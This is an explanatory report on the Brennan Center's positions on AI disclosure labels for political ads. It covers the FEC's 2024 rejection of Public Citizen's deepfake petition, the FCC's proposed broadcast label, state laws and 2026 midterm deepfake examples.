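# Ian Vandewalker, the Brennan Center and AI disclosure rules for political ads

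## Who Ian Vandewalker is, and why the Brennan Center wants AI labels

Ian Vandewalker is an American lawyer who works on money in politics and election disinformation at the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. He is senior counsel and manager in its Elections and Government Program, according to the Center's *Ian Vandewalker* page. He earned a master's degree in philosophy before his law degree, and his CV lists 2012 as the year he joined the Center. His earlier work is relevant to AI labels because it dealt with a similar gap in the rules, which often left voters unable to tell who was paying for the political ads they saw online. On October 24, 2017, he testified at a House subcommittee hearing, transcribed in the House of Representatives' *Oversight of Federal Political Advertisement Laws and Regulations* (2017). In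 testimony on California's rules, he argued that campaign finance law had not kept up with internet advertising and cited an industry estimate that online political spending would reach $1.34 billion in 2020. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, closed much of the gap in December 2022, when it extended sponsor notices to most online ads.

Vandewalker has no known article, testimony or press quotation on AI in political ads, so the positions that follow are those of the Center or his colleagues. Daniel Weiner and Lawrence Norden wrote the Center's main report on the subject in December 2023. Weiner, Yasmin Abusaif and Eric Petry signed its 2024 comment to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters, cable and satellite services. The Center's summary of its October 2023 comment to the FEC names no signatory. *An Agenda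 to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, which the Center published in February 2025, lists five authors, and Vandewalker is not one of them.

An AI label is a notice in an ad telling viewers or listeners that AI or a similar tool generated or altered the content. Statutes often call it a disclaimer. Labeling rules usually target deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos that falsely depict a person or event. Deepfake ads were so rare in 2023 that the same few examples came up in every discussion of them, but they are now common in campaigns. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the ads they followed that year did not disclose the use of AI.

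### Who can regulate what

The FEC has only the authority that the campaign finance statute gives it. It can require an ad to name its sponsor and can punish fraudulent misrepresentation, which under 52 U.S.C. § 30124 means falsely claiming to speak or raise money for a candidate or party. When the FEC turned down a petition for an AI rule in September 2024, *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* pointed out that the part of the statute about posing as an opponent binds only candidates and the people who work for them. A rule based on that part would not have restricted outside groups, which pay for a great deal of political advertising.

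The FCC's authority depends on the medium that carries an ad, so it can put duties on a television station that airs one, whoever paid for it. Its 2024 proposal for AI labels would have covered radio and television but not social media. According to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, the FCC has banned AI-generated voices in robocalls but has only considered rules for television and radio ads.

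Congress could write one rule for every medium and every sponsor, but it has not. The law firm Wiley advised clients in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that federal law does not yet regulate these ads. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) called federal legislation "essentially nonexistent" two months before the midterms.

States have moved quickly to regulate deceptive election media. The Center counted nineteen states with such laws in September 2024, plus the District of Columbia. The New York Times put the number at 26 by December 2025, and Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, put it at 31 on the day of the 2026 midterms. Most of these laws either require some disclosure or bar deepfakes shortly before an election. They also leave gaps in areas under federal authority.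 Michigan's law, for instance, exempts broadcast stations from penalties when they are paid to air an ad, and the Center reads such exemptions as deference to the FCC. The same ad may therefore carry a label in one state but not in a neighboring one.

A sponsor notice names whoever paid for a political ad, but no federal rule requires a notice that AI made the pictures or the voice. A candidate can run a fabricated clip of an opponent with a correct sponsor notice and stay within federal law. Cooksey wrote that ads which distort or even invent an opponent's statements generally do not violate § 30124 if they properly identify their source. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that some campaigns disclose their use of AI voluntarily.

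### The voter who needs to know whether it happened

The Center makes its fullest case for filling the gap in *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena*, which Weiner and Norden published on December 5, 2023. They consider several reasons to regulate this material. The two they find most persuasive are that voters need accurate information to choose between candidates and that the voting process needs protection from sabotage. They are more cautious about shielding candidates and election workers from abuse, because defamation law already offers some protection and a broad rule could chill criticism. They are even more wary of trying to improve political discourse in general, because the line between disinformation and misguided opinion is often unclear and courts may not accept so broad an aim.

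The informed-voter argument for labels builds on existing law. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 campaign finance decision, the Supreme Court treated citizens' ability to make informed choices among candidates as essential to self-government. For that reason, the law already requires advertisers to disclose who they are and where their money comes from. Weiner and Norden argue that a convincing fake harms the same interest by giving voters false information about a candidate or an event. They conclude that if informing voters justifies a notice of who paid, it would "almost certainly" justify a notice that the scene is artificial.

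One of their examples is from 2023, when Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign released AI-generated images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the public health official whom many Republican primary voters had come to dislike over Covid-19 policy. A voter who knows that the DeSantis campaign made the ad can discount its opinions, but she may still take the embrace as evidence because photographs normally are evidence. With a label, she would know not to treat the images as evidence, and the campaign could still argue that Trump had been too close to Fauci.

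Voters often have too little time to find out for themselves whether a recording is fake. Days before Slovakia's election in the fall of 2023, fake audio spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote and doubling the price of beer. His party lost a close race. It is unknown whether the recordings caused the loss. Weiner and Norden report only that some commentators speculated that they did, and the Center said in its 2024 comment only that they "may have helped" cause it.

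Checking has not become easier since. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, described tests that he and his Brennan Center colleagues ran on popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and again in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether an ad is real may well get a wrong answer. The advertiser normally knows how the ad was made, which is a good practical reason to make the advertiser responsible for disclosure.

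The argument's weakness is its assumption that voters who have the information will use it. Weiner and Norden concede that not everyone notices a label and that people can edit the label out of a clip before sharing it. Some of the other fake recordings in Slovakia carried a notice that AI had made them, but it came fifteen seconds into a twenty-second clip, and at least one researcher thought the delay was deliberate. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that even people who recognize an ad as synthetic can come away with bad feelings about the politician in it.

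### The liar's dividend

The Center also argues that as fakes become common, a politician caught on tape can plausibly claim that a real recording is fake. Its 2024 comment uses the established term "liar's dividend" for the way people exploit general uncertainty to discredit genuine material that hurts them. Michael Waldman, the Center's president, thought this was already happening. In *The Danger of Deepfakes to Democracy*, Waldman (2024) wrote that Trump had taken to calling any video that made him look bad a fake.

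A clearer case came later that year, when a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris campaign stop were AI forgeries. The supposed evidence was that her plane showed no reflection of the people. The Atlantic Council (2024) reported that thousands of people had been there, that journalists had taken their own pictures, and that the plane stood at an angle to the crowd.

The Center worries about this most when the integrity of an election is in question. Officials can rebut a false story of fraud only with accurate information that the public believes, and they already work under pressure. In the Center's 2024 survey, 70 percent of local election officials said threats had increased since 2020. If voters come to doubt all footage, even a genuine video of an orderly count won't reassure them. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring,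 and that people may end up assuming content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

However, the liar's dividend is a weaker reason for labels than the need to inform voters. A label marks a fake but doesn't authenticate a real photograph, so no rule about ads would have helped Harris, whose pictures needed no label. Labels could shrink the liar's dividend indirectly if compliance became so reliable that viewers could trust anything unlabeled. Anonymous fakes and state laws that cover only some ads make that unlikely. Still, the liar's dividend means that the harm from deepfakes extends beyond the people who believe them.

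### Why inform rather than remove

The Center still does not want AI removed from politics. In its 2024 comment, it acknowledged that synthetic media (images, audio or video generated or substantially altered by technical means, whether or not they are deceptive) can make for inventive campaigning, and that opposition figures in repressive countries have used it to reach their supporters. In *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, a brief the Center had already published, Tucker (2023) told campaigns to watch for the technology's opportunities as well as its risks. Satire is the obvious example. Axios described the cartoonish AI ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as closer to memes than to deepfakes, and it is hard to see what voters would gain from their removal.

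Weiner and Norden therefore want a limited disclosure requirement. It would cover convincing images, audio and video of events or statements that never occurred. It would apply to paid ads by candidates, by political action committees (PACs, groups whose major purpose is to influence elections), and by others if the ads urge a vote or if they depict a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, the periods used in existing campaign finance law. News reporting and parody would be exempt. Online platforms would keep public records of political ads, including whether the buyer had used deepfake technology.

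The duty to label an ad would not depend on whether it used AI. Weiner and Norden recall that in 2020 a Trump ad altered photographs to show Joe Biden "alone" and "hiding," and that Biden's campaign spliced video so that Trump seemed to call the coronavirus a hoax. Both used simple editing. Weiner and Norden would exempt most changes to a person's appearance or to a background, which can be harmless and which courts would be slower to let the government restrict. Attack ads sometimes darkened Barack Obama's skin, a practice the report mentions, and it is uncomfortable that this would probably need no label, because it changes how he looks without inventing anything he did.

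The Center favors labels for most deceptive ads partly because a sponsor who must add a notice can still run the ad, which makes labels easier to defend under the First Amendment. Weiner and Norden think a notice is not enough for the worst material, and they would consider outright bans on fakes that mislead people about when, where or how to vote and on fakes that show election fraud that never happened. Powers Gardner and Cleland, who are critical of laws that single out AI, also give reason to worry about invented fraud. They report that someone used AI during California's June 2026 primary to alter public footage of ballot counting in Los Angeles County, and that election officials now fear fabricated evidence more than a fake candidate ad.

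This group includes the best-known American deepfake. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, voters received robocalls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to stay home. The Brennan Center called it the first known use of AI voice cloning at significant scale to try to deter Americans from voting. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than twenty minutes to make. A political operative later admitted to commissioning it.

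The Center cited the calls in its 2024 comment as a sign of the growing danger, which they were, but they are a weak argument for labels. The scheme depended on voters believing that they were hearing Biden, so a label would have defeated it, and a caller willing to impersonate the president anonymously was unlikely to obey a label rule. The calls also went out by telephone, which a rule for radio and television ads would not cover. The same comment contains a better example, a 2023 television ad in which a super PAC supporting DeSantis used an AI imitation of Trump's voice. That ad had a known sponsor and ran on channels that the FCC regulates, so someone could be asked about the voice and held to the answer.

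## Asking the FEC to apply its fraud rule to deepfakes

Rather than wait for Congress to regulate deepfake ads, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC in 2023 to declare that the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, 52 U.S.C. § 30124, already applied to them. The Brennan Center supported the request, and the FEC turned it down in September 2024. The main dispute was over what it means to speak "on behalf of" another candidate.

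### What § 30124 prohibits

The statute grew out of the 1972 presidential election. According to Truthout's *FEC faces calls to regulate deceptive AI in campaign ads*, operatives for Richard Nixon's reelection campaign published documents that they falsely attributed to Senator Edmund Muskie, a potential opponent. Clause (a) deals with tricks of this kind. It applies only to federal candidates, their employees and their agents, who may not fraudulently present themselves, or a group they control, as speaking, writing or otherwise "acting for or on behalf of" another candidate or a party on a matter that is damaging to that candidate or party. It also forbids them to knowingly join a scheme to do this.

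A candidate who lies about an opponent under his own name therefore does not violate clause (a), because he has not pretended to act for anyone else. The FEC also reads "damaging" narrowly. Its notice rejecting the petition, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), repeats its 2002 explanation that the word refers to messages intended to suppress votes for the impersonated candidate or party. Cooksey, the chairman at the time, quoted the FEC's 2002 example of a candidate who distributes letters containing damaging statements about an opponent and fraudulently attributes them to the opponent.

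Clause (b) bars anyone, including groups with no connection to a campaign, from pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions or donations. In *FEC v. Novacek*, a federal court applied the clause in 2010 to the founder of a PAC called the Republican Victory Committee, who had raised nearly $50,000 by passing the PAC off as an official representative of the Republican Party. A fundraiser who lies only about how he will use the money does not violate § 30124, because the lie has to be about whom he represents.

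### Two petitions in two months

The FEC received Public Citizen's first petition on May 16, 2023. The group wanted a regulation or guidance applying § 30124 to candidates who misrepresent opponents through "deliberately false AI-generated content," as quoted in Common Dreams' *FEC rejects Public Citizen petition to regulate political deepfakes*. The petition stalled on June 22, when the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines on whether even to ask for public comments.

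The three Republicans objected to what they called a technical omission in the petition, according to Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023). One of them, Allen Dickerson, raised the more serious objection that the FEC's jurisdiction covered only campaigns that misrepresent themselves as acting for another candidate or party. He said he had fully supported asking Congress to expand that jurisdiction. *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content* (Gersony, 2023) reported that one of the Democrats was also skeptical of the FEC's authority.

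Public Citizen filed again on July 13, 2023, with a fuller argument and different wording. The new version would have applied the law's penalties to deliberately false AI content unless the ad carried a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" that the content "is generated by artificial intelligence and does not represent real events." The first petition, as Common Dreams quoted it, had no such exception. On August 10 the commissioners voted unanimously to take comments. The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023) set a deadline of October 16, and more than 2,000 comments arrived.

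The exception would have encouraged labels without requiring them. A campaign with a convincing deepfake of its opponent could have dropped the ad, run it with a clear label, or run it without one and risked a penalty. Labels are easy to add, so most campaigns that wanted to use the deepfake would presumably have added one. Obvious parodies and ads that used AI only to draw a background would have needed no label. In a joint comment, the Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023) called this kind of exception a "safe harbor" and argued that it would keep the rule from becoming a broad prohibition on AI in political communications.

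### Who is speaking in a deepfake

To bring deepfakes under clause (a), Public Citizen had to show that a candidate who fabricates an opponent's words is speaking *for* the opponent and not just lying about him. Its October 11 comment (Public Citizen, 2023) based this argument on a 2018 policy statement by Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner who read the statute narrowly. Goodman would find fraudulent misrepresentation when a message misrepresents who is speaking, lacks an adequate disclosure, would fool a reasonable person, and shows an intent to deceive.

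The disclosure requirement was the hardest to meet, because Goodman presumed that a notice of who issued an ad clears up any confusion about its source. But he allowed that an ad's content can negate its notice. Public Citizen gave the example of Candidate Jones posting a deepfake in which Candidate Smith says that the sun revolves around the earth. Viewers may know that Jones posted the video and still believe that Smith said it. A notice that the video is a deepfake would correct that belief, so on this theory the exception for labeled ads follows from the meaning of fraud. Public Citizen accepted that an ad with a prominent enough notice would not be fraudulent.

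Public Citizen also needed to distinguish deepfakes from ordinary campaign lies, which the First Amendment often protects. It argued that a candidate can answer an opponent who misstates her position by explaining what she really thinks, and voters can judge between the two, but that a candidate shown in a deepfake can only deny what voters believe they saw and heard.

The Institute for Free Speech (2024) answered that the petition described a problem for defamation law, which already covers fabricated images or words that harm a person's reputation. But a defamation suit filed in October is unlikely to produce a judgment before the November election. The Republican National Committee also argued that § 30124 is not a general ban on false statements. The ACLU thought that AI-generated speech "seldom fits" the provision, and wanted any rule to cover only speech that is objectively deceptive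 and intended to deceive. Public Citizen could accept much of that condition, since its own proposal covered only deliberate deception.

The Brennan Center filed its comment on the last day. According to its summary of the comment (Brennan Center 2023), it urged the FEC to grant the petition and update its rules for deceptive AI that impersonates a candidate, either in a rival's ads or in fundraising by third parties. This request was broader than Public Citizen's comment, which had asked only about clause (a). The fundraising part also had a stronger legal basis. A PAC that uses a candidate's cloned voice to ask for money is misrepresenting whom it represents, which clause (b) expressly forbids.

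The Center argued that campaign finance law lets the FEC address important parts of the problem, but it acknowledged that comprehensive regulation would probably require Congress to act. This was a large concession because clause (a) does not apply to outside groups, such as the super PAC that imitated Trump's voice in 2023.

### The decision of September 2024

Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024), the three Republican commissioners, acted first. In August 2024, their *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)* put forward a draft that disposed of the petition. Under a compromise proposed by September, the FEC would decline to open a rulemaking, the formal process for adopting a binding regulation, but would issue an interpretive rule, a statement of how it reads existing law. The commission approved both documents on September 19.

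The FEC approved the notice rejecting the petition by 5–1, according to Torchinsky and Roberts in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) also reported a 5–1 vote, with only the Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, dissenting. The notice it describes, which calls the law "technology neutral," could be either the rejection notice or the interpretive rule, so the vote count on the interpretive rule is less certain.

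In its interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), the FEC explained that § 30124 applies whether someone commits the fraud with AI, a forged signature or a physically altered document. It said the legal question is whether a person fraudulently presents himself as acting for another candidate or party. Public Citizen had asked whether a candidate does this by putting fabricated words in an opponent's mouth, but the FEC did not decide that question. The rule does not bind the commission or the public and does not mention labels, so a campaign that labels a deepfake cannot rely on the rule for protection.

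Public Citizen had already attacked the draft. In *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, its co-president Robert Weissman accused the commission of preparing "to punt on a simple request." Two Democratic commissioners saw more value in the compromise. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard* (2024), they wrote that it gave the public clarity before the election and credited their work with Dickerson and Trainor. They also called it a small piece of the puzzle and hoped Congress would go further.

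Cooksey gave the longest defense of the decision, in a statement he signed alone. He first argued that the FEC lacked authority. Congress lets the agency write rules only as needed to carry out the campaign finance statute, and he thought deepfakes of an opponent went "well beyond" § 30124. He took pending bills to give the FEC power over AI ads as further evidence that it had none. He also argued that the agency lacked the technical expertise to write good rules and was not ready to draw the line between unlawful misrepresentation and parody.

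Cooksey preferred to decide cases one at a time, partly because the FEC had not yet considered a single enforcement matter or advisory opinion involving AI. He described the concerns as mostly theoretical, but that argument has weakened since. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, cited a Wesleyan Media Project count of 220 AI-generated ads, backed by $137 million in spending, through October 11, 2026. The growth in spending does not affect his argument about authority.

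His last reason was free speech. A ban on deceptive AI ads would restrict political speech because of its content, so courts would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. Cooksey expected the rule to fail that test because the government had less restrictive options, and he cited the Supreme Court's description of disclosure as one. The citation is awkward against this petition because any campaign could have complied with the proposed rule by disclosing that its deepfake was fake. His objection would be stronger against a ban that made no exception for labeled deepfakes.

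### One message from three senders

Suppose Reed and Hall are running against each other for a House seat. Reed wants voters to think Hall plans to close the local veterans' hospital, though Hall has never proposed this.

Reed's staff could email voters under the Hall campaign's name, with a recording in which Hall's cloned voice announces the closure. Clause (a) covers this because the senders work for a federal candidate, pose as the opponent's campaign and want Hall to lose votes. Under the interpretive rule, the clause applies whether or not the voice is cloned.

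The FEC has acted against a similar deception by mail. In 2000, the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a California Republican, sent out a letter that criticized her Democratic opponent and carried the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. As Cooksey recounts, the commission found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law, even though a notice in very small print on the envelope's back flap identified the real sender.

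Now suppose Reed runs a video ad in which a deepfake of Hall promises to close the hospital, and the ad clearly states that Reed's campaign paid for it. This is the disputed case. Public Citizen would call the ad fraudulent misrepresentation because viewers will think the words are Hall's, whoever paid. Cooksey would say that Reed has not hidden who he is. He points to a 1993 matter in which the FEC found no violation in a Republican committee's mailer that falsely attributed statements to a candidate but identified its true source. The mailer is an imperfect precedent because the FEC regarded it as satirical, while the danger of Reed's ad is that viewers would take it seriously.

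Even so, Cooksey's reading fits the words of the statute better. Clause (a) forbids a candidate to misrepresent *himself* as acting for someone else, and Reed has told viewers that the ad is his. The 2002 example of letters falsely attributed to an opponent partly supports Public Citizen, but those letters misled readers about who sent them, which Reed's ad does not do. Until the commission or a court decides a case like this, Reed takes some legal risk, probably small. If he added a clear AI label, even Public Citizen would see no violation.

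Finally, suppose a group with no ties to Reed pays for the same video. Clause (a) does not apply, because the group is neither a candidate nor a candidate's employee or agent. Public Citizen conceded this and said outside groups were a matter for broader legislation. Clause (b) would apply only if the group also pretended to represent a candidate or party in order to raise money. The video would harm Hall and mislead voters just as much, but § 30124 would offer no remedy.

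Both kinds of video appeared in the 2026 midterms. Solender describes an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas in which an AI-generated James Talarico, Paxton's opponent, defaces a Bible with crayon. In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC, ran deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. The Georgia ads did not disclose their use of AI, and state law did not require them to.

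### A commission that could not act

The FEC promised in 2024 to apply § 30124 to new technologies case by case, but it has been unable to decide enforcement cases for most of the time since. It needs at least four of its six members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions. It lost that quorum in April 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired Weintraub. Trainor left five months later, so only Lindenbaum and Broussard remained.

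*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on December 7 that more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, roughly a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, whose confirmation would bring the commission back to four members.

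A restored quorum would not make a ruling on deepfakes likely. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a press release the reform group Issue One prepared before the vote, notes that four commissioners must agree to open an investigation or penalize a violation. With only four in office, both Democrats and both Republicans would have to agree. The agency has also lost many experienced staff.

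There is no publicly known FEC enforcement action over a deepfake from 2025 or 2026, but the commission was out of action for so long that this is weak evidence about whether deepfake ads broke the law. Candidates have looked for help elsewhere. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reported that lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic House candidate in Wisconsin, sent a cease-and-desist letter to her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden. Van Orden had posted an AI-generated video on X in which she seemed to say she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible."

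Van Orden's post closely resembles Reed's video ad in that a federal candidate fabricated an opponent's words and published them under his own name. The post could have been a good test of clause (a), but the FEC had no quorum to decide it. Van Orden answered the letter with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist."

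## Drafting a label for radio and television ads

While the FEC was still considering Public Citizen's petition, the FCC proposed a label of its own. It adopted the proposal on July 10, 2024, over the dissents of its two Republican members, and published it in the Federal Register (2024) on August 5. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the agency's Democratic chair, said the public had a right to know if a campaign had used AI to create an ad, according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*. The Brennan Center supported the proposal but thought the label should depend on whether an ad would mislead people, rather than simply on whether AI helped to make it.

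### What a station would have had to do

A station that agreed to air a political ad would have had to tell the buyer about the label rule and ask in writing whether the ad contained AI-generated content. The rule would have applied to candidates' ads and issue ads, which include any paid message about a political matter. Super PACs, which clause (a) of § 30124 does not cover, would therefore have needed labels too.

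If the buyer said yes, the station would have had to air a standard notice immediately before or during the ad. A radio station would have aired it as a spoken message: "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." A television station could have used the spoken notice or shown the text on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least four percent of the picture's height.

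The station would then have put the same statement in its political file, the public record it must keep of requests to buy political airtime. Stations keep these records for at least two years, so a journalist or rival campaign could have checked which ads contained AI-generated content after they stopped running.

If the buyer said no, the station would have had no further duty under the draft. The FCC asked for comments on what should happen if the buyer never replied, or if a "credible third party" told the station that the answer was wrong.

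Cable operators, satellite television providers and satellite radio companies would have had the same duties, but only for programming they alone controlled. The FCC had no authority over streaming services or social media.

The FCC proposed to define AI-generated content as pictures, sound or video "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depict a person's appearance, speech or behavior, or an event. Its examples were AI voices that sound human and AI actors who look human. The definition does not mention deception, so an honest ad with an AI narrator would have needed the same notice as a deepfake of an opponent.

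### What the Brennan Center wanted to change

In the comment it filed on September 19, 2024, the Brennan Center called this definition both too broad and too narrow. It considered the definition too broad because any use of AI, however small, would trigger the notice, and it expected so many ads to carry the notice that it would become meaningless. The Center proposed requiring a label only if someone had generated or substantially modified the content in a way that would give a reasonable viewer or listener a substantially different understanding of the speech or events from what actually took place. California and New York already had similar tests in their election laws.

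The Center thought the definition was too narrow because it left out cheapfakes, deceptive media made with simpler tools such as Photoshop or dubbing software. These tools can also produce convincing fakes, which mislead the voters who believe them as much as AI fakes do.

These two changes made the FCC's wording unsuitable, since a notice attributing the content to AI would be false on an ad made without it. The Center suggested describing the ad as containing "information substantially manipulated in whole or part by artificial intelligence or other technical means." This is harsher than the FCC's notice because "manipulated" is close to an accusation. That may be fair to a sponsor who has faked an opponent's speech, but it would be unfair to one who has only cleaned up the sound, so the Center's wording makes sense only with its narrower trigger.

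Finally, the Center wanted every station to have a policy on file requiring advertisers to answer its question truthfully. The FCC's draft required stations to ask the question but did not require advertisers to answer it honestly. The Center modeled this proposal on New York's law. New Mexico has a similar 2024 law, which, according to Brooks Pierce's *States Legislate on Deepfakes in Political Ads*, exempts broadcasters that require deepfakes to carry a disclaimer and give this policy to every ad buyer.

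This kind of policy would work better against outside groups than against candidates. A station can turn away a super PAC that refuses to answer. But federal law prohibits the station from censoring a candidate's ad, so a candidate who ignored the policy would probably still get on the air.

The Center called the added burden on stations "negligible." Stations already air sponsor notices and keep political files, and the FCC would have supplied the wording, so their only new tasks would be to ask the question and adopt the policy. TV Technology's *NAB Tells FCC Its Plan for Political AI Disclosure Can't Stand* reported that state broadcasters' associations told the FCC the administrative burden would be overwhelming. The FCC expected a modest burden but admitted it lacked the data to calculate it.

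The Center is probably right about the paperwork, but it did not discuss airtime. A television ad could show the notice on screen without taking extra time, but reading it on radio would take about five seconds, a sixth of a thirty-second spot. Either the advertiser or the station would have to give up that time. A narrower trigger would at least reduce the number of ads affected.

### Four ads under the two triggers

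The four ads below make it easier to judge the choice of trigger. Two are real ads from 2023, and all four are assumed, for comparison, to run on a television station.

| Ad | FCC's definition | Brennan Center's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage with AI color correction | Probably needs a label | No label |
| Super PAC ad with a cloned Trump voice | Needs a label | Probably needs a label |
| Republican Party ad with invented street scenes | Needs a label | Hard to say |
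| Clip dubbed without AI to change a candidate's words | Unclear | Needs a label |

The color-corrected ad is the best argument for the Center's version. A station could argue that software that adjusts real footage has not "generated" it, but a cautious station would air the notice anyway. Viewers told that the ad contained AI might then wrongly suspect that the scene was fake.

Never Back Down, the super PAC supporting DeSantis, made the ad with Trump's cloned voice, and the words reportedly came from a post Trump had written on social media. The ad would still need a label under the FCC's definition, which covers any AI voice that sounds human, whatever it says. Under the Center's trigger, the super PAC could argue that the ad misled nobody about Trump's views, since the words were his.

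Trump had never spoken the words in the ad, and viewers would have believed that they were hearing a recording. His tone of voice was also invented, and tone can change how people take a remark. For these reasons the ad probably needs a label, and the Center's comment lists it among its examples of deepfakes. It would certainly need one if the super PAC had written the words itself.

The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *AI in Political Attack Ads* describes a more recent ad, a 2026 YouTube video in which an AI version of James Talarico read what were apparently his own old tweets and added invented remarks approving of them, such as "so true." Those remarks would give viewers a false idea of what he thinks of the tweets now, so the ad would clearly need a label under the Center's trigger.

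The Republican National Committee's ad showed invented scenes of urban chaos and migrants streaming across the southern border. The Verge Today quotes its caption as an "AI-generated look into the country's possible future" if Biden won again. The Center's trigger compares what viewers believe with what took place, but the ad showed events that had not happened. Viewers who read the caption would know the scenes were imaginary, but others might mistake them for news footage.

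The Center did not explain whether a sponsor's own caption should affect whether an ad needs the standard notice. Ignoring the caption would be safer, because otherwise sponsors could avoid the notice by writing something vaguer in smaller letters.

The dubbed clip shows that the definition in the FCC's draft is unclear. The Center assumed that it covered only generative AI, while the proposal's critics thought "computational technology" included Photoshop. The critics' reading fits the words better, since dubbing software is computational. But under that reading, the station would have had to announce that AI had made a clip that was made without AI. The Center's trigger and wording would prevent this.

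Edited clips can still be hard to judge. Trump once sued a television station in Rhinelander, Wisconsin, over an issue ad in which one of his speeches was edited to make him seem to call Covid a hoax. The station replied that the edit had not materially changed his meaning, and the case was dismissed. The Center's trigger would lead to the same argument over whether such an ad needed a label, often with only days left before an election.

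### Did the FCC have the authority?

The main legal objection came from Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted against the proposal and now the FCC's chair. In his *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he argued that Congress had given the FEC exclusive authority over campaign finance law, including the notices on television and radio ads. He cited *Galliano v. United States Postal Service* (1988), in which a federal appeals court held that the Postal Service could not add its own disclaimer rules for mail soliciting political contributions.

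The Center replied that the FCC has long regulated political ads alongside the FEC, and that the FEC's interpretive rule, adopted the same day, would cover very few of the ads in question. Its reply is fairly convincing, because Carr himself accepted that the FCC may require stations to disclose an ad's sponsor. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, still thought in October 2024 that the FCC should leave the matter to the FEC, according to Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* (2024). By then the FEC had declined to write a rule, so his advice would have left these ads without a federal label.

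But even if the FEC's role does not exclude the FCC, the FCC needs a statute that allows it to require this notice. It relied largely on section 303(r) of the Communications Act, which lets it make rules in the public interest to carry out the Act. The free-speech group FIRE (2024) answered that a federal appeals court had rejected this kind of argument in 2002, in *Motion Picture Association of America v. FCC*. The court held that the FCC must have authority from another provision before it can consider the public interest.

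The other provisions give the FCC little support for requiring an on-air notice. EPIC, a privacy research center, said in its *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) that the FCC had the authority, citing section 317, which requires stations to identify sponsors. FIRE objected that section 317 covers only who paid for an ad. Section 315 covers candidates' ads, but it forbids stations to censor them, and FIRE argued that adding a notice that casts doubt on an ad would interfere with it. Issue ads do not have this protection, but section 315 does not address on-air notices for them either.

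Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, went further and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great political or economic importance. It cited an estimate that campaigns would spend $10.2 billion on ads in the 2024 election cycle. That figure overstates the stakes, since the notice would have cost a tiny fraction of it. But FIRE's simpler argument does not depend on the doctrine, and a court could well have struck the rule down. The Center hardly answered that argument, with only one sentence in its comment agreeing with other groups that the rule fit within the FCC's powers.

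### Harmless uses and dishonest answers

The definition was easier to criticize. Americans for Prosperity listed edits that could trigger the notice, such as removing a blemish from a candidate's face, placing a flag behind her, or translating an ad with an AI voice. Carr predicted that lawyers would tell clients to put the notice on every political ad to avoid liability. FIRE added that a notice on a harmless ad would imply the ad was deceptive.

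The Center agreed with much of this, which is why it wanted a narrower trigger. EPIC proposed a more specific notice instead. It pointed out that an AI-generated jingle and a deepfake of an opponent would get the same announcement, and that a dishonest advertiser could add some AI to a truthful ad to make people doubt it. EPIC's version would tell viewers, for example, that the ad contained AI-generated depictions of a candidate. The two ideas are compatible, and a label that appeared only on misleading ads and identified the fake part would be more useful than the FCC's notice or the Center's.

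The Center's trigger also has a drawback that its comment does not mention. An advertiser can easily say whether it used AI, but whether a reasonable viewer would be misled is a matter of opinion, and the advertiser has an interest in saying no. The station would have to accept that answer or decide for itself whether a political ad would mislead viewers.

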